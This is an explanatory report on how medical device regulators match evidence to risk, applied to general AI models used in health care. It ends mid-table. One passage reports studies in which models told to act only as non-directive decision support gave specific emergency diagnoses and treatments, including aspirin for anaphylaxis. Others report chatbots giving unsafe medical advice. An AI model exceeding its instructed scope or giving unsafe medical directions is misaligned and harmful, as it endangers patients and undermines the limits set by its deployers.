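# What counts as adequate evidence before a general AI model is used in a high-stakes role

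## How do medical device rules match evidence to risk?

A general AI model can do many kinds of task, and its developer did not build it for any single one. The best-known examples are the large language models behind chatbots, which many writers call foundation models. The same model can explain a blood test, advise someone with chest pain, draft an insulin order or run a computer network. Before it does such work, a regulator, a hospital, the company that sells it or the patient who types in a question has to decide whether to let it. They must decide before anyone knows how the model will fail in that role, or how often.

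More testing helps, but it can't cover everything a general AI model will face, because the model accepts free text and a small change in wording can change its answer. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, judged that it would be unreasonable to evaluate every input such a model might meet. It wrote this in *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices*, a discussion paper for its outside advisers in November 2024. Any decision to use the model therefore rests on partial evidence, and it is hard to say how much is enough. Medical device regulation has long followed the principle that the riskier the product, the more evidence its maker must produce.

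People usually use a model in a deployed configuration, meaning the model together with its instructions, tools, data access, safeguards and interface. A change to any of these can change what the model does, so evidence about one configuration may not hold for another. A high-stakes role is a use in which a wrong output or action can cause serious or irreversible harm. A risk tier is a level of risk for which a rule requires a given level of evidence.

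Evidence comes in four main kinds. A benchmark tests the model on a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, without real users. Simulated use imitates deployment with written cases, actors, patients played by another model, or mock computer systems. In a prospective trial, researchers plan the study in advance and follow real users or patients, often after randomly assigning them to have the tool or go without it. Postmarket surveillance means collecting and acting on evidence about a product after its release.

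### The two errors

A wrong decision either allows a use that does more harm than good or blocks one that would have helped.

The basic case for risk tiers comes from comparing the expected loss from allowing a use with the expected loss from blocking it. Let p be the probability, on the evidence so far, that the use is harmful on balance. Let H be the loss from allowing a harmful use, and B the benefit lost if a regulator blocks a use that would have helped. Allowing the use has an expected loss of pH, and blocking it has an expected loss of (1 − p)B, so allowing it is better when p is below B / (B + H). If H and B are equal, the threshold is 50%. If H is nine times B, the threshold falls to 10%, and the regulator needs much stronger evidence of safety before allowing the use.

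By the same calculation, the strictest rule is not necessarily the safest. B depends on what people would do without the product, so it is larger for a patient who has no doctor within reach than for one on a hospital ward. Collecting evidence also takes time, and a use that would have helped stays blocked while a trial runs. Wrongly blocking a device is harder to notice than wrongly authorising one, because an injured patient can report the injury or sue, while a patient whom a blocked device would have helped will probably never find out. Regulators can make the choice less stark by allowing a narrower use, or by requiring the maker to keep collecting data as a condition of approval.

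### Three classes and one standard

US law sorts medical devices into three classes. Under the U.S. Code's *Classification of devices intended for human use*, a device belongs in Class I if general controls are enough to give reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective. General controls are the duties that apply to all devices, such as registering with the FDA, reporting adverse events and running a quality system. A tongue depressor is a Class I device.

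Class II devices need more than general controls, and regulators know enough about them to say which additional measures would be sufficient. These measures, called special controls, can include performance standards, patient registries, postmarket surveillance and guidelines on what clinical data to submit.

A device belongs in Class III if there is too little information to conclude that general and special controls would be adequate, and if it supports life, is of substantial importance in preventing impairment of health, or presents a potentially unreasonable risk of illness or injury. Its maker needs premarket approval, the most demanding form of review.

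The class definitions depend on how well regulators understand a device's risks as well as on how dangerous it is. A dangerous device can be in Class II if regulators know enough about its dangers to write controls for them, and the FDA can move a device down from Class III as it learns more. A device with no earlier counterpart starts in Class III by default, whatever its actual risk.

All three classes share one legal standard, "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness, but the amount of evidence needed to meet it varies. According to *PMA Clinical Studies*, FDA's guide to the studies behind premarket approval, there is reasonable assurance that a device is safe when its probable benefits outweigh its probable risks, for its intended uses and with adequate directions and warnings. There is reasonable assurance that it is effective when it will give clinically significant results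 in a significant portion of the target population. No rule fixes a maximum rate of serious error or a minimum number of patients, and qualified experts have to judge each case.

The FDA may rely only on "valid scientific evidence" to decide whether a device is safe and effective. This includes well-controlled investigations, partially controlled studies, studies without matched controls, well-documented case histories by qualified experts, and reports of significant human experience with a device already on the market. It excludes isolated case reports, random experience, reports with too little detail to evaluate, and unsubstantiated opinion. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) still allows the FDA to use this weaker material to identify a device whose safety or effectiveness is questionable, but not to help show that a device is safe and effective.

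The evidence requirements are stricter for effectiveness than for safety. Evidence of effectiveness must come mainly from well-controlled investigations, which need a stated objective, a method for choosing subjects that limits bias, and a comparison. The comparison can be with no treatment, a placebo, an existing treatment, or historical records where the course of a disease is predictable. The device under test must also be standardised in its design and performance. This is easy for a hip implant but harder for software that gives different answers to the same question, or that runs on another company's model, which may change during the study. The FDA can accept other valid evidence where the requirement for controlled studies does not reasonably fit the device.

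Congress also tried to keep the FDA from asking for more evidence than it needs. When the agency tells a maker which clinical data it will need for premarket approval, it must consider the "least burdensome" way to evaluate effectiveness that would be reasonably likely to lead to approval. It must also consider whether controls after release could reduce the data needed beforehand.

### Routes to the market

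A device's class largely determines how its maker gets it to market. Most Class I devices are exempt from premarket review, so their makers can sell them without it if they follow the general controls. The FDA has also exempted some types of Class II device. Software is not regulated as a device if its maker intends it only for purposes outside the legal definition of a device, such as hospital administration.

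Most devices of moderate risk go through premarket notification, known as 510(k) after a section of the device law. The maker must show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. Both devices must have the same intended use. If their technological characteristics differ, the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and data must show that the new device performs as safely and as well as the predicate. The maker does not have to show independently that the device helps patients. Sandalow, Adams and Loud (2025), in *FDA Oversight*, a guide for policymakers, describe this as the fastest and least burdensome route and note that it often requires no clinical trial.

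A device of low or moderate risk that has no predicate can take the De Novo route. Its maker has to show that general controls, alone or with special controls, give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. If the FDA agrees, it creates a new device type in Class I or II, usually with special controls. Makers of similar devices can then use the first device as their predicate and go through 510(k).

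High-risk devices require premarket approval. The maker must submit its own evidence that the device is safe and effective, normally including clinical studies, and show how the results apply to each condition and patient group it wants to offer the device for.

### The international matrix and Europe's Rule 11

The US classes apply to everything from bandages to pacemakers. In 2014 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, proposed a scheme for software alone in *Software as a Medical Device* (2014). It places a product by two features, the seriousness of the patient's condition and the significance of the information that the software gives. The most significant information serves directly to treat or diagnose. Below that is information that drives clinical management, for instance by picking up early signs of a disease or supporting the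 safe use of a drug. Information that merely informs clinical management, such as a list of treatment options, ranks lowest. The combinations give four categories, with IV the highest:

| Patient's condition | Treats or diagnoses | Drives clinical management | Informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

The matrix is a recommendation that binds no one until a national regulator adopts it. A later forum document, IMDRF (2025), builds on the matrix by explaining in more detail how software's features relate to its hazards.

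In the European Union, Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation, as adopted in 2017, is binding and classifies software largely by the decisions it supports. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in Class IIa, unless those decisions could lead to a serious deterioration in health or to surgery (Class IIb), or to death or irreversible deterioration (Class III). Software that monitors bodily processes is in Class IIa, or in Class IIb if it follows vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger. All other software is in Class I. Makers of Class I software can generally declare compliance themselves. From Class IIa upwards, compliance must be checked by a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state. Makers in every class must carry out a clinical evaluation, but they may be able to base it on data about an equivalent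 device, which is similar to the idea behind 510(k).

To compare the three schemes, suppose an app uses a diabetic patient's carbohydrate intake and blood glucose level to calculate a recommended insulin dose.

- In the United States, the FDA has treated prescription calculators of this kind as Class II devices and cleared them through 510(k).
- On the international matrix, Rimsys, a company that sells software for regulatory work, gives such an app as an example of Category II. That fits if the app drives the management of a serious condition. If the patient injects whatever dose the app shows, it is arguably treating the condition, which would make it Category III.
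- Under Rule 11, the app informs a treatment decision, so it is at least Class IIa. Too much insulin can cause severe hypoglycaemia, which points to Class IIb, and since severe hypoglycaemia can kill, a strict reading could put the app in Class III.

The same arithmetic thus falls in the middle class in the United States, probably in the lower half of the international scale and probably in the upper half of the European one. The schemes differ because US classification depends on which controls would be adequate given current knowledge, the matrix on how much the information matters, and Rule 11 on the worst that could follow from the decision. The matrix and Rule 11 both grade the consequences of a mistake, regardless of the app's error rate. The evidence required at each tier has to establish how likely a mistake is, so a high tier protects patients only if that evidence is good.

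### The evidence behind authorised AI devices

The FDA keeps a public list of AI-enabled devices, which allows a check on what the US scheme produces. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 authorisations from September 1995 to June 2026. Annual authorisations rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025, and about three-quarters of the total are in radiology. (Some products appear more than once, because each new version can need its own authorisation. Alshahrani puts the number of distinct devices at 1,195.)

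Of the 1,614 authorisations, 1,553 (96.2%) came through 510(k), 40 were De Novo grants and 21 were premarket approvals. The share from the two more demanding routes has fallen, from 11 of 42 authorisations before 2016 to 28 of 977 since the start of 2023, as one would expect when the number of possible predicates grows.

Little clinical evidence for AI medical devices is public. The FDA listed 691 AI devices as authorised up to July 2023, and its decision summaries give no study design for 323 of them. Only 53 summaries report any prospective data, six cite a randomised trial, and three report patient outcomes such as survival. Among the summaries that state a sample size, the median is 300. Only 31 summaries describe the demographics of the people studied, so for most of these devices an outsider cannot tell whether those people resembled the patients a hospital would use the device on.

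A later count supports this. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked at 1,357 devices authorised up to December 2025 and could link 34 of them to a registered clinical study. In 28 of those 34 studies, the main measure was diagnostic accuracy or another surrogate outcome, meaning a measure that stands in for the result people care about. Three studies mainly measured an outcome that directly affects patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to function.

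The title of that paper claims somewhat more than its method can support. The figure of three is better read as a minimum, because the researchers found registered studies mainly by following links in the FDA's summaries. They would have missed a trial that a hospital or university ran after clearance, or one that was missing from a summary.

Hayes (2025), in *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA*, reported on an analysis that looks much more favourable: 505 of 903 devices (55.9%) had a clinical performance study at the time of clearance. The two results are compatible because a clinical performance study need not follow any patients. It can consist of running the software on stored scans and comparing its readings with those of experts. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* breaks down the evidence for one specialty: 68.6%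 of devices had a retrospective analysis of this general kind, 8.6% had a formal clinical trial, and 22.8% had no reported clinical testing and relied on their similarity to a predicate.

### How a strict tier can yield thin evidence

Nearly all these devices are in Class II, where the law requires the same reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness as for a pacemaker. The evidence is thin because of the steps between this legal standard and the studies done to meet it.

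One of those steps is the 510(k) comparison between a new device and its predicate. If the predicate never had a trial, a new device can match it without one. The new device can then serve as a predicate itself, so later devices can also be cleared without a trial. Alshahrani cites work by Muehlematter and colleagues, who traced the ancestry of AI devices and found that for many the chain leads back to products without AI. Small losses can also add up. Suppose, hypothetically, that reviewers accept a new detection tool if it finds at most two percentage points fewer cancers than its predicate. After five generations, a tool could find ten points fewer than the original without any single comparison exceeding the limit.

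Companies can also avoid large trials because "valid scientific evidence" is a broad category, and a retrospective study on stored images can qualify. They can choose claims that need less support, too. A company that offers its software as an aid to a radiologist, who makes the final call, has less to prove than one that offers to replace the radiologist. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that investors reward clearance more than proof of benefit, and that insurers pay for cleared devices whether or not anyone has shown that they improve outcomes. Under those conditions, a company that runs a large trial takes on a cost and a risk that its competitors avoid.

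There is a reasonable defence of equivalence, however. If a new device differs only slightly from one that doctors have used for years, a new trial would be expensive and add very little evidence. The older device's record is itself evidence, and the law recognises it as such. Speed also matters, because delay is a form of the second error. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* covers 952 AI devices authorised up to 2024, and gives median review times of 134 days for 510(k), 264 for De Novo and 349 for the few premarket approvals. Those figures exclude the time a trial would have taken before the maker applied.

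The most discouraging statistics include many products that hardly anyone would expect to undergo an outcome trial. Alshahrani counts 399 of the 1,614 authorisations as imaging equipment, such as ultrasound machines and scanners, with AI functions built in. If software removes noise from a scan, the sensible test is whether the image is accurate, and a trial large enough to detect an effect on deaths would be out of proportion. The public summaries also omit some of what the FDA saw, and Abulibdeh and colleagues accept that missing publications do not prove poor oversight.

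This defence is convincing when the new device is close to the old one and the old one was properly tested. It is much weaker for software that offers a diagnosis or recommends a treatment, because a correct output helps only if a clinician or patient acts on it well, and tests on stored images cannot measure that. *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025) calls for special mechanisms to evaluate language models and argues that regulation will need to focus on patients' health outcomes.

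A device built on a general model would probably fail the first condition, at least to begin with. In its 2024 discussion paper, the FDA said a generative device could well raise different questions of safety and effectiveness from an older, non-generative device with the same intended use. Such differences would rule out 510(k) and leave De Novo or premarket approval. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* found in June 2026 that the agency did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device.

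Once the FDA authorises a general model through De Novo, later makers can cite it as a predicate. Of the 40 De Novo grants on the AI list, 22 created device types under which the FDA later cleared 181 more devices through 510(k). The evidence for the first general model could therefore end up supporting many others. Each later maker would still have to show that its product has the same intended use as the first, which is hard for a product that will answer almost any question.

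## What is the intended use of a model that can answer anything?

Intended use determines whether a product is a medical device at all, before questions of its class or predicate arise. The part of the US definition that matters most for software, quoted in the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), covers an article "intended for use" in diagnosing, curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. A product's capabilities do not settle the question. A kitchen knife can open an abscess, but it is not a surgical instrument unless someone offers it as one. Similarly, a general AI model can suggest diagnoses and treatments while its developer offers it as a general-purpose assistant for tasks such as writing and coding.

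### How US law infers intent

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Meaning of intended uses* defines intended use as the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for a product's labelling. The FDA can therefore infer intent from what a company says, from the product's design or composition, and from the circumstances of its distribution, without proving what the company's managers privately had in mind. *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use* (2021), a briefing by the law firm Sidley, lists evidence that can count, including directions to the sales force, internal documents, claims the company never made in public, and the well-known uses and abuses of the product.

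According to FDA Law Blog's *Proposed Changes to the Device Intended Use Regulation* (2017), FDA reviewers typically take a new device's intended use from the maker's own submission, especially the draft labelling. Once the device is on the market, the agency can draw on much more evidence of intended use. A general chatbot reaches the public without any submission, so there is no agreed text to start from when arguing about its intended use.

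Developers also know that people ask their chatbots about symptoms. The regulation allows the FDA to infer intent when a company knows that people use its product for a purpose it neither labels nor advertises. However, the FDA will not infer a new intended use solely because a company knows that health care providers use or prescribe its device in an unapproved way. Minsk (2021), a lawyer, notes that the agency may still weigh such knowledge together with other evidence.

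As worded, the exception covers only devices that the FDA has authorised or exempted from premarket notification, and only their use by health care providers. A chatbot with no authorisation, used mostly by the public, seems to fall outside it. The developer's knowledge could then help to show a medical purpose, although the FDA does not have to conclude that.

### What a disclaimer achieves

A disclaimer is a statement by the company, so it is evidence of intent. Disclaimers also seem to keep most language models unregulated in practice. *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) gives them as the reason the FDA does not regulate most of these models. But claims or design features that indicate a different intent can outweigh a disclaimer.

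The clearest test case is ChatGPT Health, a health version of OpenAI's chatbot that launched in January 2026 and can draw on medical records a user uploads. OpenAI's announcement describes it as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), written by two students for the Petrie-Flom Center, argues that it is a medical device anyway. The paper predicts that people will use it to avoid the time and expense of seeing a doctor, and treats the lack of guardrails against such use as a feature of the product's design.

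The argument about guardrails would also apply to search engines, which have none against medical use, yet few people would call them medical devices. The product's name, its use of medical records, and OpenAI's promise that it will help people understand their test results are better evidence of a medical purpose. Even this evidence is disputable, because explaining what a test measures is different from telling a patient what is wrong. The FDA had left the product unregulated when the students wrote in May 2026.

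Users may not see a disclaimer when they ask a question, even if the model's announcement included one. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested a series of models on 500 common medical questions, asking each question three times. The share of answers that explicitly said the model was not a medical professional fell from 26.3% for the one model from 2022 to 0.97% for models from 2025. Advice to see a doctor did not count as a disclaimer, so the answers may have been more cautious than these figures suggest.

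It is also unclear how much disclaimers protect patients. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* cites earlier work suggesting that they barely change behaviour, but also a study in which people who heard a disclaimer were more likely to contact a health professional.

### The exclusion for clinical decision support

Under a 2016 law, software that helps health care professionals make decisions is not a medical device if it meets four criteria. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (FDA, January 2026) explains how the agency interprets them. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) compares this guidance with the 2022 version and notes that the FDA did not ask for public comment on the new one.

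**Criterion 1** rules out software whose maker intends it to analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern of repeated measurements. A single blood glucose result is acceptable, but a series of readings from a continuous monitor is not. The FDA now adds that vital signs taken occasionally, such as at separate clinic visits, generally do not form a pattern. Gonzalez and Newberger see this as a clarification more than a change. An ordinary photograph becomes a medical image once software analyses it for a medical purpose, so a general model offered to doctors for assessing phone pictures of moles would fail this criterion.

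Under criterion 2, the software may work with medical information such as symptoms, test results, clinical guidelines and published studies. In 2022 the FDA limited information about a patient to the kind that clinicians normally discuss with each other or with patients. It now accepts other patient information if well-understood sources support its relevance to care. It still expects general reference material to be independently verified. A model that answers from everything in its training data, good and bad, does not obviously meet that expectation.

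Under **criterion 3**, the software must make recommendations that inform a health care professional's judgement without replacing or directing it. A ranked list of treatments meets this criterion. Under the 2022 guidance, software that gave a single answer was a device. The FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is a tool that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events, though the FDA would still regulate the tool if it predicted an event within the next 24 hours. Software covered by this policy is still legally a device, and Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the FDA can withdraw the policy.

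The third criterion also excludes software for the public. The FDA states that software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device, regardless of how good its advice is.

**Criterion 4** requires that the professional be able to independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The FDA recommends a plain-language account of the intended users and patients, the inputs, the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. Software for urgent decisions fails this criterion because the professional is unlikely to have time for a review. In 2026 the FDA relaxed the level of detail it expects, so a summary of the general approach can now be enough.

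*From “assistant” to “autonomous”* (2026) argues that language models cannot meet the fourth criterion because nobody can inspect the calculation behind an answer in a clinically useful way, and a model's explanation of its reasoning is only more output. It adds that a model's citations may be invented or may not support the claim. The objection about inspection demands more than the FDA does, since a doctor can check a recommendation against a guideline without knowing how the software arrived at it. The objection about citations is stronger, because opening every source leaves a doctor with little time saved, and skipping that check means relying on the software.

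### The exclusion for general wellness

Makers of consumer products can try a different exclusion. Software for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle, such as an app that tracks sleep or encourages exercise, is not a device if it is unrelated to diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*, the statute does not exclude software marketed with the claim that healthy habits can help people live well with a chronic condition such as type 2 diabetes. But the FDA chooses not to enforce the device rules for such software if the risk is low. This policy does not cover claims to treat an anxiety disorder.

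The FDA also widened this policy on 6 January 2026. A wearable that estimates blood pressure or blood glucose can now qualify as a wellness product if it does not pierce the skin, its maker offers the estimates only for wellness, and it meets several other conditions. The FDA had argued in an earlier warning letter to WHOOP, a wearable company, that estimating blood pressure was inherently linked to diagnosis. Gonzalez and Newberger think the new policy leaves that letter with little force.

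The wider policy is of little use to the developer of a chatbot that discusses illness. It excludes any product whose labelling, advertising, interface or functionality includes treatment guidance, prompts for specific clinical action, or references to specific diseases. The restriction on references to diseases is hard to reconcile with the permitted claims about type 2 diabetes, but the restriction on treatment guidance alone would disqualify most medical conversations. The FDA also cautions that being covered by the policy does not show that a product is safe or effective.

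Makers whose software still counts as a medical device now have less official advice on evidence. On 7 January the FDA withdrew its guidance on how to clinically evaluate such software, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*. Three weeks later, the FDA's reissued guidance on decision-support software still listed the withdrawn document among existing policies and linked to the international regulators' copy.

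### The same question to two products

Suppose a patient writes that a blood test showed a high potassium level of 5.9 and asks whether to stop taking a blood pressure tablet. A consumer health chatbot and a general assistant that run on the same model both tell the patient to skip the next dose and get a repeat test that day.

The health chatbot does not qualify for the decision-support exclusion, because its user is a patient, or for the wellness exclusion, because its answer guides treatment. If its maker intends it to answer such questions, it is a medical device. The maker can still deny that intent, but this is harder to defend when it sells the product for health and connects it to medical records.

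The general assistant qualifies for neither exclusion, for the same reasons, but a product needs an exclusion only if it would otherwise be a device. Its developer makes no medical claims, and the main evidence of a medical purpose is the developer's knowledge that people ask such questions. In practice the assistant will probably remain unregulated, even though its answer is identical and could do the same harm.

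Under European law, whether a chatbot counts as a medical device also depends on its intended medical purpose. *Reaching the last mile* (2026) finds that when a chatbot has several roles, its status typically depends on the intended use with the highest risk. A friendly or personal tone does not by itself make the chatbot a device. The highest-risk rule helps classify a product whose maker acknowledges a medical role, but it changes little for a general assistant.

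### Medical advice that nobody has claimed to offer

Weissman and colleagues tested whether instructions could keep a general model from acting like a medical device. They told 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Llama-3 to act as decision-support tools without FDA authorisation, supporting a professional's judgement and avoiding specific directives, especially in emergencies. They then asked for preventive advice, followed by help with an emergency: cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis, stroke or opioid overdose. They ran each scenario five times per model.

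For preventive care, every final answer stayed within the instructions. In the emergencies, all of GPT-4's answers and 52% of Llama-3's gave the kind of specific diagnosis or treatment that would make decision-support software a medical device. Adding 48 examples word for word from the FDA's guidance did not change the overall rates.

The researchers judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate. That seems to conflict with the examples they published, in which Llama-3 recommends aspirin for anaphylaxis and for an opioid overdose, neither of which aspirin treats. Refusing to help would not have been safe either, because some of the other advice, such as giving naloxone for an overdose, could save a life if a bystander followed it.

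The study shows that a company could not rely on written instructions to keep the tested models within a narrow intended use. However, the study is small and its models are old. It also does not show that GPT-4 was an unlawful device, because it measured output, while the legal question is about intent.

A newer audit, *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026), tested far more models, 41 in all, without casting them in a clinical role. The models received 19 mental health cases, each written as if by a clinician, a caregiver or the person affected. Across 35,055 answers, many models gave clinicians something like a professional consultation and gave the public simpler, more hedged advice. When asked about one type of treatment, such as medication, models more often named options they had themselves rated as inappropriate, usually with conditions attached. The researchers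 deliberately set no correct answers, so the audit shows what models recommend but not how often they are wrong. They also queried the models directly, without the added instructions and safeguards of a consumer product.

In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians evaluated four public chatbots' answers to 222 requests for advice on primary care. They rated 5% of Claude's answers unsafe, and 13% of those from GPT-4o and Llama. Those chatbots are also out of date, so the rates may not hold for current ones. But the study does show that a product can give unsafe medical advice at a measurable rate even when its maker has not claimed a medical use for it.

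### How far the off-label comparison goes

Doctors often use drugs and devices "off label", meaning for a purpose the FDA has not authorised. Weissman and colleagues use the same term for what would happen if the FDA authorised a language model for one purpose and people asked it about others. The comparison is useful there because it shows that the law can tolerate uses a regulator has not reviewed, and that a company's knowledge of those uses does not automatically create a new intended use.

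The comparison with off-label prescribing works much less well for today's general assistants. A drug prescribed off-label is already authorised for at least one use, and its maker has produced evidence for that use, including information about dose and side effects that may help a doctor judge another. A general assistant that has never been through review has no authorised medical use to depart from.

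Off-label prescribing also relies on a licensed professional who knows the patient and is accountable for the decision. When a patient asks a chatbot for advice, there may be no such person. Unlike a drug, a chatbot can also influence the choice of treatment by proposing a new one in response to any question, so its maker cannot treat that advice entirely as someone else's choice.

### UpDoc: a conversation around fixed dosing rules

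A developer can give conversational software a testable intended use by keeping the medical decision out of the conversation. UpDoc, a Californian company, sells prescription software that helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin. The FDA's database entry for the product, *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2025), classifies it as a drug dose calculator. The agency cleared it on 23 December 2025, 85 days after receiving the application.

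The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes what the clinician, the patient and UpDoc's software each do. The clinician sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets, the rule for adjusting the dose, and the safety protocols for non-emergency low or high glucose. The patient reports readings, meals, symptoms and doses by voice or text, or connects a glucose monitor. The software then computes the instruction from the clinician's plan. The dosing logic is deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same dose.

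The summary marks clinical studies "Not applicable". UpDoc showed that its product was equivalent to d-Nav, an earlier insulin system with the same intended use. The FDA relied on usability studies with patients and clinicians, and on software documentation that included testing, risk analysis and cybersecurity. The summary does not give the number of participants or any error rates.

This evidence may well be adequate for the dosing rules. Engineers can check fixed arithmetic against known answers, and a clinician chooses the rules for each patient. The conversation is harder to test. If a patient says "one fifteen" and the software records 150, the rules will calculate the dose from the wrong reading. The summary reports no rate for such mistakes. UpDoc's pre-approved plan for later changes requires data imported from other sources to match manual entries exactly, but the summary gives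 no comparable figure for speech.

Public records do not establish whether the conversation runs on a language model. The summary mentions a "Conversation Service" but not a language model. UpDoc says its product is the first patient-facing language model that the FDA has cleared, but the Congressional Research Service found in June 2026 that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device. They could both be right if a language model handles the conversation and the FDA does not count the product as a generative device. The summary does not show whether this is the case.

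Whatever produces the conversation, the FDA evaluated a dose calculator for one disease that operates within limits a clinician sets for each patient. No language model chooses the dose, and the plan for later changes requires the dosing logic to remain deterministic. The clearance is therefore not evidence that a general model can choose an insulin dose safely.

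## How could one model be placed in several risk tiers?

UpDoc's product has one medical task, so the FDA could put it in one class. But a general model could explain a blood test to one patient and advise the next about chest pain, and a mistake in the second conversation is far more likely to kill someone. In August 2026 the FDA suggested a way to grade such roles separately, in a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI.

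The FDA's paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* has no legal force. The agency explains on the paper's web page that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change of policy. The paper also leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, thinks the paper's ideas for review before sale fit existing processes, but some of its ideas for monitoring after sale may need new authority. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts have broader doubts about the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties.

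Formal policy could take years. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that the FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and that the key guidance followed years later. In the meantime, the agency can make policy through individual decisions. Change control plans, for example, set out in advance the changes a manufacturer may make and how to test them. The FDA accepted the first of these plans as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorised them.

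### The two axes

The FDA's grid places each software function by what it does and by how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions on the activity axis:

- Non-directive information, such as a score for the risk of a future cardiovascular event.
- Action-directing information, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care.
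- Action under a health professional's supervision, such as prescribing a drug or starting a set of clinical orders.
- Fully autonomous action.

The other axis runs from limited to severe consequences. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices authorised, gives the FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low on the grid. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department and advising on a change in basal (long-acting) insulin both rank high, even though the software only provides information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than autonomously ordering clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

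The FDA treats directiveness as a matter of degree and judges it by substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" does not make an answer less directive. The agency is also considering whether a function carries more risk when its user is a patient instead of a professional, or a generalist instead of a specialist. Measurement functions may also be ranked as higher risk, even if they only report a number, because users often cannot check how the software arrived at it.

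Lenz compares the grid to ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. The comparison helps to show what the grid leaves out. The expected harm from a single use is roughly

e × u × s

where e is the probability that the output is wrong, u is the probability that someone acts on a wrong output before anyone catches it, and s is the severity of the harm that follows. The activity axis is a rough guide to u, and the consequences axis measures s. Neither axis measures e, so the maker has to establish it with evidence. A function in the worst corner of the grid can still be safe if it is almost never wrong. One in the mildest corner can do a lot of harm if it is often wrong and millions of people use it.

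Separating u from s also helps with a dispute about patient-facing functions. The FDA might move these functions up the consequences axis because patients are less able to recognise an error. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to presuming that a function is riskier because its user is a patient. It contrasts a tool that recommends an immediate change of medication with one that gives a patient information to discuss at a future appointment.

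The Chamber is right that these two tools differ, but the activity axis already separates them. The FDA is also right that patients catch fewer errors, which is a reason to expect a higher u. It doesn't change s, because an insulin overdose is equally dangerous whether a doctor or a chatbot advised it. The Chamber suggests tracing the actual path from output to clinical action, including who reviews the output and how qualified they are. That would estimate u better than a blanket adjustment for patients.

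### The product and the model inside it

The FDA would evaluate "the final user-facing device, as configured and intended to be deployed", not the foundation model on its own. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that benchmark results for the model alone are unlikely to establish the competence of a device built on it. For example, two insulin tools could run on the same model, but only one might have access to data on a patient's kidney function. A dose that looks reasonable without that data may be dangerous given the patient's kidney function, and testing the model alone would not reveal this difference between the tools.

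A company that builds a device on someone else's model may know little about that model, and the model's developer may not want to share trade secrets with a customer. The FDA therefore asks whether a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File" would help. The developer would send the agency confidential information, and device makers could cite it in their own applications with the developer's permission. According to Innolitics, the contents the FDA is considering include the model's architecture, the sources of its training data, its known failures in health care, its results for different patient groups, and a commitment to give notice of updates.

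In an article in the trade publication MedTech Dive, the lawyer Brigid Bondoc compares the idea to an arrangement for drugs. The maker of a gel capsule may not want to disclose its ingredients to the drug company that buys it, but the FDA needs to know them to assess the drug. The comparison is weaker for a model that changes after the developer files the information, so the commitment to give notice is especially important.

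A master file would not authorise a model for any use, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective. The FDA recognises that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". A developer that earns most of its money outside medicine may decide the filing is not worth the effort.

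### One model in four roles

Suppose a hospital group uses the same model in four roles, with different instructions and tools for each. The FDA's definitions suggest the following positions:

| Role | What the function does | Harm if someone relies on a wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Explains a laboratory result to a patient | Non-directive information | Usually limited, occasionally severe |
| Advises a patient with chest pain | Action-directing information | Severe |
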